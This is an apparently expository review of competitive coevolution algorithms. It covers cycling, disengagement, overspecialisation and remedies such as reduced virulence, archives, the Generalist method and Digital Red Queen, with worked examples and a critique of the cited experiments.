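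They also tested whether a richer environment would help robots keep their abilities. Avoiding walls is useful against any opponent, so a sudden change in behaviour that loses this ability should be less likely to spread. They evolved robots in five arenas with different sizes and obstacles instead of one. Performance rose significantly in some runs, but the average rose only slightly and only in the first 20 generations. The idea is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

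Nolfi and Floreano suggest that cycling may sometimes be the best available outcome. They took the best robots from their experiments and evolved new opponents against each one alone. In most set-ups, including the one where prey had cameras, the new robots evolved to beat that robot almost every time. They argue that if every strategy has a simple counter, no completely general strategy exists, and a population does best by switching to whatever works now. They expect selection in such populations to favour individuals whose behaviour a few mutations can change.

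Their result shows that each champion had a weakness, but it does not rule out a general strategy that evolution failed to find. Calling the cycle optimal is also an overstatement, even if no general strategy exists. In an even matching game, a population that cycles wins half its contests on average. A population whose members choose between the two strategies at random does equally well, and unlike the cycling population, it cannot be exploited by any opponent.

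Other experiments have shown the same pattern. Simione and Nolfi call limit cycles, in which populations keep returning to similar strategies, the most common outcome of competitive coevolution. They attribute these cycles to "opportunistic" changes, which improve results against current opponents but worsen them against others. Selection in the plain algorithm favors these changes as if they were real improvements, whether the losses occur because strategies beat one another in a circle or because current opponents don't test a particular ability.

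### Does oscillation protect old skills?

Hill (2025) argues in *Co-Evolving Complexity* that cycling prevents forgetting. Hill trained a team of four defenders to survive on a ten-lane grid against an attacker that chooses each enemy unit's lane, speed, health and other properties. Both sides used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

According to Hill, the attacker may start by sending units down both sides of the grid, which forces the defenders to spread out. It then switches to sending one unit behind another in a single lane, which forces the defenders to gather there. Hill argues that the defenders have to keep a broad range of skills because the attacker may return to any strategy it has abandoned.

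The flaw in this argument is that defenders can lose a skill before the attacker returns, because a possible future attack doesn't reward them for being prepared. Williams's example has the same oscillation, and there it results from forgetting. Oscillation could preserve skills if the attacker returned to each strategy before the defenders lost their answer to it. In the example with the guards, the ability to watch the door would survive if burglars returned to it every other generation, but not if they returned every fifty generations. In Nolfi and Floreano's best run, the prey gave up constant movement for 22 generations and then had to rediscover it.

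Hill measured how often the agents used four tactics after 500 training episodes, averaged over 100 runs, and compared the results with those of agents that acted at random:

| | Both sides trained together | Both sides random |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends units down both sides | 94.0% of episodes | 10.3% |
| Attacker sends units one behind another | 98.2% | 6.73% |
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% | 0.837% |
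| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 0.548% |
| Average length of an episode | 83 steps | 19 steps |

Trained agents used these tactics much more often than random agents. Training against a learning opponent also mattered, because defenders trained against a random attacker spread out in only 13.2% of episodes and gathered in 9.3%. But the tactics were defined by positions and timing rather than skill. For example, Hill counted defenders as spreading out whenever no two of them shared a lane for five consecutive steps.

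These figures cannot show that the defenders kept their old skills, because all the figures come from the end of training and Hill did not test the final defenders against attackers from earlier in training. The longer episodes do not show this either, because their length depends on both sides. Hill presents a rising and falling curve of survival time as evidence of an arms race, but describes it as an illustration of the typical pattern, not as data from a single run.

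The figures also suggest a different explanation for any skills the defenders retained. An attacker that used one tactic in 94.0% of episodes and the other in 98.2% must have used both in at least 92.2%. By the end of training, then, the defenders faced both tactics in nearly every episode, and such constant practice would preserve both skills without any oscillation. To test Hill's claim, researchers would need to save attackers throughout training, identify periods when a tactic disappeared, and measure whether defenders from the end of each period could still beat earlier attackers that had used that tactic.

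## Disengagement and overspecialisation in coevolutionary algorithms

The fourth premise of the argument for progress is that the two sides stay closely enough matched. It fails completely when every individual on one side beats every individual on the other. The two populations have then disengaged, and selection has no differences in fitness to act on.

### When every score is the same

In the simplest numbers game, where the higher number wins, suppose that a population of hosts contains the numbers 30, 40 and 50. The table shows how they do against two different sets of parasites:

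| Host | Wins against parasites 25, 35 and 45 | Wins against parasites 70, 75 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 40 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 50 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The weaker parasites rank the hosts correctly. The stronger parasites beat every host, so all three hosts get the same score, even though the host with 50 is still the best. The stronger parasites also score the same as each other, so selection cannot favour a parasite with 80 over one with 70. Both populations then reproduce at random and drift until a host happens to win or draw.

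Watson and Pollack demonstrated this failure with the numbers game and called it loss of gradient.

In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) biased mutation to make the game easier for parasites than for hosts. He evolved 25 of each, and each individual was a string of 100 bits that started as all zeros. An individual's number was its count of ones, and each individual met five random opponents. When mutation replaced a host's bit, the new bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a parasite's new bit was a 1 three times out of four. Without selection, hosts therefore drift towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75.

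In a typical run, both populations came close to 100 before they disengaged. They were disengaged from generation 150 to 175 and again from generation 250 to about 500, and fell back towards 50 and 75 each time. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' bias to 90%, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged.

The size of the gap explains the difference. If the average number of ones has settled at its long-run value in both populations, a drifting host has about 50 ones with a standard deviation of 5, and a parasite with the 75% bias has about 75 with a standard deviation of 4.3. A random host then matches or beats a random parasite in about one contest in 10,000. The populations played 250 contests per generation, but members of the same population are related and have similar numbers of ones, so contact can take hundreds of generations to return. With the 90% bias,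 the host's chance of matching or beating the parasite is about one in 50 billion per contest.

Three things make disengagement more likely:

- One side has an easier task. At first it is easier to evade a pursuer than to catch an evader. In the computer scientist Daniel Hillis's well-known experiment of 1990, sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order) evolved against lists that were hard to sort. It is much easier to be a jumbled list than a network that can sort it.
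- Populations are small or individuals meet few opponents, so fewer contests are close. Cartlidge found that larger populations and samples made disengagement rarer but did not eliminate it.
- Selection removes the opponents that keep the race going. When parasites are ahead, the only ones that still distinguish good hosts from bad are those that sometimes lose. These have the lowest scores and leave the fewest offspring.

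Disengagement is harder to identify in nature. Cartlidge cites a 1983 fossil study which found that, for much of the past 60 million years, predators that chased prey over open ground were less well built for running than the hoofed animals they hunted. He takes this as a sign of some disengagement. But the predators must have been catching something, and slower predators still select for faster prey if the slowest prey die. Miconi and Channon point out in *Strikes-Out Algorithm* that a lineage that could no longer beat any opponent would normally go extinct, whereas an algorithm refills such a population every generation.

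### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Seth Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, takes its name from the observation that a disease that kills its hosts too quickly may spread less well. It gives the highest fitness to parasites that win only a set share of their contests. Let x be a parasite's wins divided by the wins of the best parasite in its generation. Its fitness is

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

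where the virulence λ lies between 0.5 and 1. The formula peaks at x = λ. If each parasite meets eight hosts and the best parasite wins all eight contests, the fitnesses are:

| Wins out of 8 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With λ = 1, a parasite's fitness always rises with its wins, as in the plain algorithm. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that loses two contests does best, so parasites that can tell hosts apart remain in the population. In Cartlidge's experiments, this kept the two sides engaged at both levels of bias in typical runs.

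The formula cannot re-engage populations that have already disengaged. If every parasite wins all eight contests, x = 1 for all of them and their fitnesses are equal whatever λ is. Cartlidge confirmed that switching to λ = 0.75 during a period of drift made no difference. Setting λ = 0.75 does matter when chance brings the populations back together, because the first parasite to lose a contest then gets the highest fitness. In the plain algorithm that parasite gets the lowest fitness, and the populations tend to disengage again in the next generation.

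Reduced virulence also weakens the pressure on hosts. Cartlidge measured this effect by making a single population compete against itself, so that it could not disengage. After 600 generations, the average share of ones was 99.1% with λ = 1, 94.8% with λ = 0.75 and 75.1% with λ = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that keeps the populations engaged, but nobody knows that value in advance.

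He then evolved networks of 45 comparisons to sort lists of 13 numbers, and could check each network against every possible input. In populations of 25, networks evolved with λ = 0.75 or 0.5 sorted significantly more inputs than those evolved with λ = 1. When opponents came from anywhere in the population, this advantage shrank as populations grew to 225, as expected if it came from preventing disengagement. With λ = 1, coevolved lists were no better than random lists until the populations reached 100. Most random opponents are too easy or too hard to be a good test, but a few are always close enough to be useful. In the numbers game, hosts evolved against random parasites averaged about 60 ones, compared with about 50 for hosts that had disengaged.

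Later methods adjust the virulence automatically. *Autonomous virulence adaptation*, which Cartlidge developed with Driss Ait-Boudaoud in 2011, lowers λ when the parasites' average score is above a target of 0.56 and raises it when the average is below. Someone still has to choose its three settings.

### Substitution of the fittest

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, proposed a method with no settings. It slows the population that is ahead and speeds up the one that is behind. Let δ be the difference between the two populations' average scores. Whenever δ has risen since the last generation, the method replaces

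κ = nδ^(1/δ)

individuals in each population of n, rounded up. If parasites win 75% of their contests and hosts 25%, then δ = 0.5, and with 25 individuals on each side κ = 25 × 0.5², or 7 after rounding. Copies of the seven worst parasites replace the seven best, and copies of the seven best hosts replace the seven worst. No individual moves from one population to the other. The method also adds δ to every host's score and subtracts it from every parasite's, without letting any score go above 1 or below 0. This makes many scores equal and selection among the leaders more random.

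The method weakens when the gap becomes very large. Once κ exceeds half the population, which by the formula happens when δ reaches about 0.64, the copying partly cancels out and only n − κ individuals change. When δ = 1, κ equals the whole population and nothing changes, so this method cannot restore contact after complete disengagement either. Below that point, it can abruptly remove the leading population's best lineages. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge call this a "cull" effect and warn that it might cause sudden disengagement in more realistic tasks.

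Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being*, compared the three methods in the numbers game, using 55 combinations of mutation bias and 100 runs of 1,000 generations for each. The table counts the combinations in which all 100 runs succeeded:

| Method | Populations never disengaged | Some host reached 100 ones |
|---|---|---|
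| Reduced virulence | 11 | 18 |
| Autonomous virulence adaptation | 22 | 16 |
| Substitution of the fittest | 35 | 17 |

Substitution was much better at keeping the populations engaged, but it was no better at producing perfect hosts. One reason is that some runs with adaptive virulence disengaged only after a host had reached 100. Another is that two populations can stay well matched at a low level.

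In a harder task, the researchers evolved meal and exercise plans for users of a health recommender, with populations of 30 to 510. Adaptive virulence prevented disengagement most reliably, but substitution found better plans and reached an acceptable standard with populations of 130, while the other methods needed 260. With 260 or more individuals, disengagement was rare even without a remedy, so some experimenters could use larger populations instead if they have enough computing power.

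### Changing the contest or the comparison

An experimenter can also change what counts as success, rather than how wins translate into fitness. In one well-studied task, rules evolve to decide whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros. Strings close to an even split are the hardest to classify, and the strings tend to evolve towards an even split until no rule can classify them. In one remedy, a string scores zero if a rule classifies it correctly and otherwise scores its distance from an even split. The best string is then the easiest one that still defeats the rule. Cartlidge notes that this works well but depends on knowing what makes a test case difficult, which experimenters don't know for most tasks.

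Another approach, the friendly competitor, uses two host populations. Parasites score by losing to the friendly hosts and beating the hostile ones, so a parasite that beats every host scores lower than one that beats only the hostile ones. The method requires three populations instead of two, and it assumes that the same parasite can be easy for some hosts and hard for others.

When Miconi and Channon first evolved two populations of simulated creatures to compete for a cube, their algorithm compared creatures only by wins and losses, and disengagement was severe. They then had two members of the same population compete in turn against one common opponent and scored them on a continuous measure, so that even if both lost, selection could favour the one that lost by less. They report that this eliminated disengagement in tasks with continuous scores. Each comparison needs only one new contest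 because the algorithm reuses the previous result.

But a narrower defeat helps only if it is a step towards winning. A predator that gets closer to its prey is probably a better hunter, but a chess player who takes longer to lose may only have learned to delay. The method also fails if the scale has a floor. If predators are scored on how quickly they catch prey, all those that never catch any score the same.

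### Improving at one thing

Populations can stay engaged and still improve in the wrong respects, a problem called overspecialisation or focusing. Cartlidge imagines two populations of tennis players, one of which has slow reactions. The other population gains by hitting the ball harder, and power keeps rising while accuracy, agility and stamina decline. The resulting players could lose to an all-round player from outside these populations.

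Watson and Pollack's version of the numbers game for this failure gives each player several numbers, and the number on which the two players differ most decides the contest. With only two numbers, this is the same as comparing totals, because the larger difference always outweighs the smaller one. The game is then transitive. With more numbers, a player can win on one and be worse on all the others. Here are three invented players with ten skills each, scored from 0 to 10:

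| Player | First skill | Second skill | Each of the other eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Specialist | 9 | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Newcomer | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

The specialist beats the all-rounder because its lead of 4 on the first skill is larger than its deficit of 3 on any other. The newcomer has none of the last eight skills, but it beats the specialist because its lead of 6 on the second skill is larger than its deficit of 5 on the first. A population's total skill could therefore fall from 50 to 27 to 12 even though each new type beats the one before it. The all-rounder would beat the newcomer, with a lead of 5 on each of the last eight skills, but it may have disappeared by then.

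The specialist's fall is an example of what Miconi and Channon call overspecialisation. Evolution refines a solution against its current competitors until a trivial solution that poses a completely different problem displaces it. They distinguish this from opportunism, where a trivial solution wins by exploiting one specific weakness in a sophisticated one. In both cases the displaced solution may have been better against most opponents.

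Focusing can occur without intransitivity, though intransitivity makes the example worse. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack (2003) found that focusing in transitive games can cause coevolutionary algorithms more trouble than intransitivity does. They also proved that a large class of coevolutionary problems can be treated as games that compare lists of numbers, so focusing is probably a problem well beyond toy examples.

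Funes and Pujals reach a more favourable result for a two-number game that Bucci devised, in which a mutant replaces its parent if it is higher on either number. Two thirds of these replacements lower one of the numbers. But with the same mutations as in their intransitive game, the average replacement raises each number by 4/(9π), or about 0.14, so the player again improves steadily. Their model has a single player, though, whose mutants always face their parent and so are tested on both numbers every time. In a two-population race, the opponents may all test the same skill for hundreds of generations, which leaves the other skills unprotected from harmful mutations.

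### Stable but mediocre

In a mediocre stable state, both sides settle into play well short of the best, and neither is under pressure to improve. Researchers often blame collusion, although the players need not intend it. In Cartlidge's example, two populations of chess players alternate colours. If everybody loses on purpose when playing black, everybody wins half their games, the same share as if they all played well.

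As described, this arrangement looks unstable. A player who tried to win with both colours would still win every game as white and might win some as black, so this strategy should spread. It would fail only if the populations had lost the ability to play black competently, because a small improvement as black would then still lose to a competent white player. Mutation can destroy an unused skill, so the arrangement can be hard to leave even though it was easy to enter.

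Cartlidge produced a more stable case in an experiment he called the coin toss game, which had 50 hosts and 50 parasites, each a string of 100 letters, H or T. A parasite with more Hs was more likely to toss heads, and one with equal numbers tossed heads half the time. After heads, the host had to have Hs in the same positions as at least 30 of the parasite's Hs, and after tails it had to match at least 30 of the parasite's Ts in the same way. A host made entirely of Hs beats an evenly mixed parasite whenever the toss is heads and loses whenever it is tails. To win after either toss, a host has to resemble the particular parasites it meets, which is much harder.

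He ran the game with λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, with and without resource sharing, in which hosts that beat the same parasite split the reward, so it pays to beat parasites that few others can beat. The typical runs differed as follows:

- With λ = 1 and no sharing, the hosts switched back and forth between mostly Hs and mostly Ts, and the parasites won most contests.
- With λ = 1 and sharing, half the hosts specialised in Hs and half in Ts. The parasites became evenly mixed, each side won about half its contests, and the populations stayed that way.
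- With λ = 0.5 and no sharing, hosts evolved that could match some parasites after either toss.
- With λ = 0.5 and sharing, the hosts first split into two groups of specialists and, around generation 440, became generalists.

The split population scores as well on average as one that guesses at random, so the average score does not show that each individual loses after the wrong toss. Sharing produced variety and stopped the cycling, but the varied state was itself stable. Lowering virulence ended that stable state because parasites then gained by winning less than the best parasite did, which moved them away from the even mixture.

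Even the generalist hosts had made little lasting progress. When Cartlidge tested champions from different generations against each other, these hosts did well against recent parasites but poorly against much earlier and much later ones. They were following the parasites through the difficult part of the game and losing their old adaptations.

### Telling the failures apart

Fitness curves can be flat in all of these cases. The table lists the patterns an experimenter would expect in three kinds of data, and includes cycling for comparison. Real runs often combine several failures.

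| Failure | Scores within a generation | Champions tested across generations | Fixed tests or outside opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | All equal, usually all wins on one side and all losses on the other | A solid block of wins for one side; later champions may lose to opponents from before contact broke | Both sides decline towards what mutation alone would produce |
| Overspecialisation | Clear differences | Gains against opponents with the same weakness, then a sudden loss to a new type | One skill rises while others stay flat or fall |
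| Mediocre stable state | Close to half on both sides | No trend, often a fine patchwork | Steady results, well below the best possible |
| Cycling | Clear differences that rise and fall | Repeated reversals, regular or irregular | Rises and falls with no lasting gain |

Equal scores do not always mean failure. Once every sorting network in a population can sort every list, all the lists lose equally and drift, even though the networks have reached the best possible result. Cartlidge calls this asymmetrical disengagement. Selection still removes networks damaged by mutation, at least until the lists become too easy to expose the damage. Only a fixed test can distinguish such a population from one that leads because its opponents are weak.

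Unequal scores don't prove engagement either. Cartlidge measured engagement by counting how many of the possible scores occur. With five opponents and wins, draws and losses, there are 11 possible scores, and if 8 occur the measure is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.7. But in a game involving chance, two equally good players will often get different scores. A better check is to replay the contests with fresh opponents from the same generation and see whether the same individuals score highest. If the ranking changes completely each time, selection was acting on chance differences.

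Comparing champions is also unreliable during disengagement. When everybody has the same score, the choice of champion is arbitrary, so a grid of champions compares individuals picked almost at random. Comparing whole generations, as Bader-Natal and Pollack did, avoids this problem. In the coin toss game, however, a split population and a population of generalists could both average one half. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at each host's results after heads and after tails.

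## Keeping old opponents and varied opponents as remedies

Two populations can stay evenly matched while forgetting old skills or improving only against the kind of opponent they happen to meet. Unlike nature, an experimenter can counter this with a program that stores past opponents, brings them back, and deliberately maintains many kinds of opponent. The aim is to make the third and fifth premises of the argument for progress true by design, so that a population keeps its old abilities and also does well against opponents it has not met.

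### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew (1997) introduced the simplest archive, the hall of fame, in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*. The algorithm saves the best individual from every generation, and later candidates compete against saved opponents as well as current ones. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, together with a method for choosing a strong and varied sample of opponents.

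Suppose that burglars use the door for 10 generations and the window from then on, and that watching the door as well as the window lowers a guard's score by 10%. In the plain algorithm, the guards soon stop watching the door. With a hall of fame, a guard that watches only the window still loses to the 10 saved door burglars. At generation 60 these make up a sixth of the archive, so this guard scores 83%, while a guard that watches both scores 90%, and the ability to watch the door survives. After generation 100 the door burglars make up less than a tenth of the archive, so guards that watch only the window score higher, which means the archive has only delayed the forgetting.

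Scoring every candidate against every saved champion also takes a lot of computation. With 100 individuals on each side, a run of 700 generations needs about 49 million contests, compared with 140,000 if each individual meets one opponent per generation. Testing each candidate against ten randomly drawn champions reduces the total to 1.4 million. But by the end of the run, a candidate has only a 1.4% chance of meeting the latest champion, so a mutation that defeats that champion's new tactic brings almost no reward.

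The hall of fame also produced the result mentioned earlier, in which Nolfi and Floreano's robots made steadier historical progress with stored champions but sometimes lost to robots evolved without them. Simione and Nolfi repeat the explanation that a growing number of old competitors pushes evolution towards a local optimum too early. They add that the archive contains only a few distinct kinds of opponent, so the robots adapt to those few and do poorly against others.

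This explanation is plausible because all the saved champions come from one lineage, so even a large archive can be a narrow test. The experiment therefore suggests that saving old champions helps a population keep old abilities but does little to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents.

### What can an archive safely discard?

An algorithm that stores every individual and tests each newcomer against all of them cannot forget. This soon takes too much computation, so several researchers have looked for archives that discard some individuals and still guarantee progress.

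One early design, Rosin's covering algorithm, alternates between searching for a first player that beats every stored second player and a second player that beats every stored first player. Its guarantee requires an unlimited archive. It also stalls when no strategy beats every opponent, for example when guards can watch either the door or the window but not both, so neither choice stops every burglar.

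De Jong (2004), in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, wanted a guarantee that would hold despite such trade-offs. He calls the individuals to be improved learners and their opponents tests, which a learner either passes or fails. He shows that an archive can lose abilities if it saves space by dropping tests that look redundant. Suppose the archive's only learner passes test A and fails test B. Test B is harder, so the algorithm drops A. A new learner then arrives that passes B and fails A. It does better on the only remaining test, so it replaces the old learner, and the ability to pass A is lost. Keeping a few extra layers of second-best learners, along with the tests that separate them, only delays the problem. For any fixed number of layers, de Jong constructs a sequence of arrivals that causes the archive to lose an ability.

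His archive, IPCA, follows these rules:

- A new learner enters only if no stored learner passes every test that it passes.
- A stored learner leaves only if another passes all the same tests and at least one more.
- A new test enters if it is needed to show that a new learner is useful.
- No test ever leaves.

If a learner in the archive can pass every test in some set of stored tests, the archive will always contain a learner that can. The stored tests stay the same, and a learner is removed only when its replacement passes every test it passed. Each newcomer also passes a combination of tests that no single learner in the archive could pass before. De Jong calls this monotonic progress.

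He tried IPCA on a game in which each learner and test had three numbers. A learner was compared with a test only on whichever number was highest for the test. Mutations lowered numbers more often than they raised them, and rounding hid small improvements. IPCA kept improving over 10,000 generations, while the same algorithm without the archive got worse. The test archive grew throughout. A layered version kept its archives small and also made sustained progress, but without IPCA's guarantee.

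The guarantee holds only if something supplies the archive with improvements and results do not depend on chance. If there are finitely many learners and tests, and each has some chance of appearing, the archive eventually contains the best possible collection, but this could take longer than any computer will run. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) acknowledges that there was no bound on how long such archives take to get close to a solution.

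The guaranteed progress is also modest. Suppose one learner passes the first 99 of 100 stored tests. A newcomer that passes only the hundredth must be admitted to the archive, and its admission counts as progress. The archive's learners together now pass all 100 tests, but the newcomer is a much worse choice than the first learner.

Researchers who want a good all-rounder may prefer the MaxSolve algorithm, which de Jong (2005) introduced in *The MaxSolve Algorithm for Coevolution*. It guarantees monotonic progress towards the best average score, and on one test problem it was more efficient than IPCA for a range of settings. Ficici proved that best average score is not monotonic, but the two results are compatible if progress means that the number of stored tests passed by the best learner never falls. Suppose that learner X passes three tests and learner Y passes one, and the algorithm discards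 Y. If three new tests then arrive that only Y could have passed, the best stored learner still passes three, so the number has not fallen, even though Y would have passed four.

The Nash memory, which Ficici and Pollack proposed in 2003, aims for a Nash equilibrium instead. It stores the strategies in the current equilibrium mixture in one set, and strategies that the mixture does not currently need in another. The second set matters because of cycles. In the earlier example where A, B and C beat one another in a circle, B is the equilibrium when only A and B have appeared. If the memory has kept A in reserve when C arrives, it can calculate the new equilibrium, a mixture of all three. If it has discarded A, it settles on C, which loses when A reappears.

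De Jong notes that progress is guaranteed only if the reserve has no size limit. The equilibrium mixture usually contains far fewer strategies than the undominated set that IPCA keeps, which makes it easier to work with. But a game can have many equilibria, and some give worse results than others. The original Nash memory also applied only to symmetric games, which excludes predators and prey. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games where the two sides have different strategies.

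### Opponents that tell candidates apart

These archives preserve what the search finds, but they do not make it find better solutions. Yo and de Jong studied which tests help most, using the previous section's task, in which rules classify strings of bits. They used nine-bit strings, which allow only 512 possible tests, so they could measure the true quality of every rule.

One study compared four ways of scoring rules and tests. The plain method rewards a test for defeating many rules. The others give more credit for rare results, or for telling rules apart. If half of 100 rules pass a test, the test separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of rules. If 99 pass, it separates 99 pairs, and if all of them fail, it separates none. Rewarding separation therefore discourages the impossible tests that cause disengagement.

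Coevolution used 64 of the 512 tests per generation. For the same number of contests, all four versions produced better rules than an algorithm that tried every rule on all 512 tests, especially early on. The best version based 70% of a test's score on difficulty and 30% on separating rules, with extra credit for separations that few other tests made. Yo and de Jong report extremely small p-values for its advantage, but these overstate the evidence because they come from comparing averages generation by generation over the same ten runs, and successive generations are closely related. Still, the experiment shows that a few well-chosen opponents can be more useful than a complete set.

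### Varied opponents in practice

Evolving several kinds of opponent at once also broadens the test. In 2019, DeepMind trained its StarCraft II system AlphaStar in a league where agents played frozen copies of earlier agents, and some agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) describes the league as a form of competitive coevolution.

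Nolfi and Pagliuca's *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares several such remedies on the same task, in which a simulated predator robot chases a simulated prey. Each of four methods had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The plain archive method, the hall of fame, draws opponents at random from all earlier champions. MaxSolve\* limits the archive's size by removing a champion if another does at least as well against opponents from every period of the run. The original MaxSolve discarded opponents on the assumption that superiority is transitive, which is unsafe for predators and prey. Archive\* lets ten separate populations on each side contribute to a shared archive.

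The Generalist method, which Simione and Nolfi introduced in 2019, has no archive. The 2025 version keeps 80 individuals on each side. Every 20 generations, it copies ten of them and evolves the copies against a varied subset of opponents. It then tests the results against all 80 opponents and replaces the worst individuals with those that do better. Simione and Nolfi compare the opponents held back for this test to the validation data that machine-learning researchers use to detect overfitting.

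Suppose a robot raises its score against ten training opponents from 50% to 70%, but its score against the other 70 falls from 50% to 45%. Its average over all 80 falls to 48.1%, so the method rejects the change. The change would count as an improvement only if the fall were less than about three percentage points. The plain algorithm would measure only the 20-point gain.

To compare the methods, Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases and tested robots from the end of the run against opponents from each phase. If a lineage has improved without forgetting earlier skills, older opponents should be steadily easier to beat.

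| Method | Source of opponents | Lineages evolved per side | Number of phases back over which opponents kept getting easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | All earlier champions | 1 | 4 |
| MaxSolve\* | Up to 25,000 selected champions | 1 | 4 |
| Archive\* | Champions of ten populations | 10 | 3 for predators, 5 for prey |
| Generalist | 80 current opponents | 80 | All 10 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist method improved without reversals. In cross-tests, its predators and prey did better than those of every other method. Two of its predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 champion prey from the other methods, and two of its prey did the same against the other methods' predators. Archive\* did better than the plain archive, and MaxSolve\* and the plain archive did not differ significantly.

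Surprisingly, the method with no memory of past opponents forgot least. The plain archive probably did poorly partly because of dilution. Each candidate met ten opponents for at most 1,000 steps each, so 75 billion steps allow for tens of thousands of generations. By the end, a candidate facing ten champions drawn at random from the archive would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting the latest one.

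The comparison cannot establish that the Generalist method succeeded because it rejected narrow improvements. The method also kept 80 lineages on each side, while the plain archive kept one, and a larger population might have helped on its own. Archive\*, which kept ten lineages, also beat the plain archive. Simione and Nolfi's 2019 experiments separate some of these factors. Simione and Nolfi found that progress was faster when they chose well-differentiated opponents and gave more weight to results against strong ones. Every group in the 2025 comparison used an archive or a filter, so it does not resolve whether using a hall of fame is better than using neither, a question that Nolfi and Floreano's experiment raised.

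Even the best champions had specific weaknesses. The Generalist predator spun on the spot, and a prey could neutralise another predator by circling it counterclockwise, which always provoked the same avoidable attack. Nolfi and Pagliuca do not know whether the progress would continue indefinitely or whether the ranking of methods would hold for other contests.

### Digital Red Queen

More recently, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) directly varied the length of the memory of past opponents in *Digital Red Queen*. They evolved programs, called warriors, for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Warriors share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and can copy themselves, search for enemies or overwrite each other's instructions. The last one running wins.

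A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, the algorithm looks for a warrior that does well against earlier champions. At every step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed reward equally, so a warrior scores more by surviving and by eliminating others. The search keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many parallel processes it starts and how much memory it touches. The search did worse without this division into types, especially in later rounds. The winner of each round joins the list of champions and stays unchanged afterwards.

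Kumar and colleagues first evolved specialists against one human-written warrior at a time. Of 294 human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one specialist, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them. Success against one opponent did not prepare a warrior for opponents it had not evolved against.

They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors, varying how many past champions each new warrior had to face. When that number rose from one to ten, the number of rock-paper-scissors triples among champions fell by 77%. In any such triple, at least one champion loses to an earlier one, so the result mainly shows that champions kept more of their ability to beat their predecessors, not that superiority in Core War had become transitive. Some reduction is unsurprising because the algorithm selected for beating those predecessors, although training took place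 in group battles and the researchers counted triples in one-on-one battles.

Generality is stronger evidence of absolute progress. Kumar and colleagues define it as the share of 317 human-written warriors, none of them used in training, that a warrior beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion, and one of the warriors they present beat or tied 84.5% of the human programs. But the runs with only one opponent still had a form of memory, because every round of the search started from all the earlier champions, which kept their abilities available to build on. A run that started only from the latest champion would be a fairer test of whether a lineage can get better against unfamiliar opponents without memory.

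The study is also limited to one game and mainly one model, though larger models did not help much in preliminary trials. Each run follows a single line of champions, so it cannot show two populations disengaging or cycling together. Warriors from different runs came to behave more alike and changed less in each round. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a sign of convergence on one general-purpose strategy, but the effect was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. The slowdown within each run is partly a product of the method, because a new champion makes up half of the test when there are two opponents but only a tenth when there are ten.

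### Proofs about how long coevolution takes

Benford and Lehre have recently proved several results about how the computation needed to find a good strategy grows with the size of a game, which experiments cannot show. Their results cover simple games in which two players take turns, both have the same moves available, and the player who cannot move loses. Nim is the best-known example.

Their algorithm stores the probability of choosing each move in every position of the game, rather than an archive. In each generation it uses these probabilities to create many pairs of strategies, plays the two strategies in each pair against each other, and sets the new probabilities to the frequencies of moves among the winners. No probability may fall below a small minimum, so moves never disappear completely, as they can in an ordinary finite population.

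*Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* studies a game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes, which consists of n challenges. In each one, the challenger picks one of two questions, each of which has one right answer. A responder who answers correctly stays the responder, while a mistake swaps the players' roles. Whoever is the responder at the end wins. To be unbeatable, a player must know the right answer to both questions in every challenge.

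Benford and Lehre proved that their algorithm very probably finds a perfect strategy within about n² games, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of challenges. The best previous bound was about n⁵. They also proved that the algorithm cannot do much better than n² with populations of the size they analysed. An evolutionary algorithm that tests candidates only against random strategies, and has no built-in preference for particular moves, almost certainly needs at least 2^(n/8) games, they showed. That is about 5,800 games for 100 challenges and about 10¹⁵ for 400.

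Suppose a player who is otherwise perfect makes a mistake with 50 challenges left. The opponent becomes the responder, and the player loses only if the opponent then answers all 50 challenges correctly. A random opponent has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of doing this, so there is effectively no selection against the mistake. Opponents that have already learned the last 50 answers win every time. Players therefore learn the game backwards from the end, and learning each answer depends on opponents having learned the later ones.

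Opponents also have to be varied. If all challengers choose the same question, none of them tests the answer to the other one, and the population can lose it. The proof requires that, in challenges already learned, challengers keep choosing each question between one eighth and seven eighths of the time. A new mutation rule helps by occasionally replacing a move with a random one, most often at positions where the population has no strong preference.

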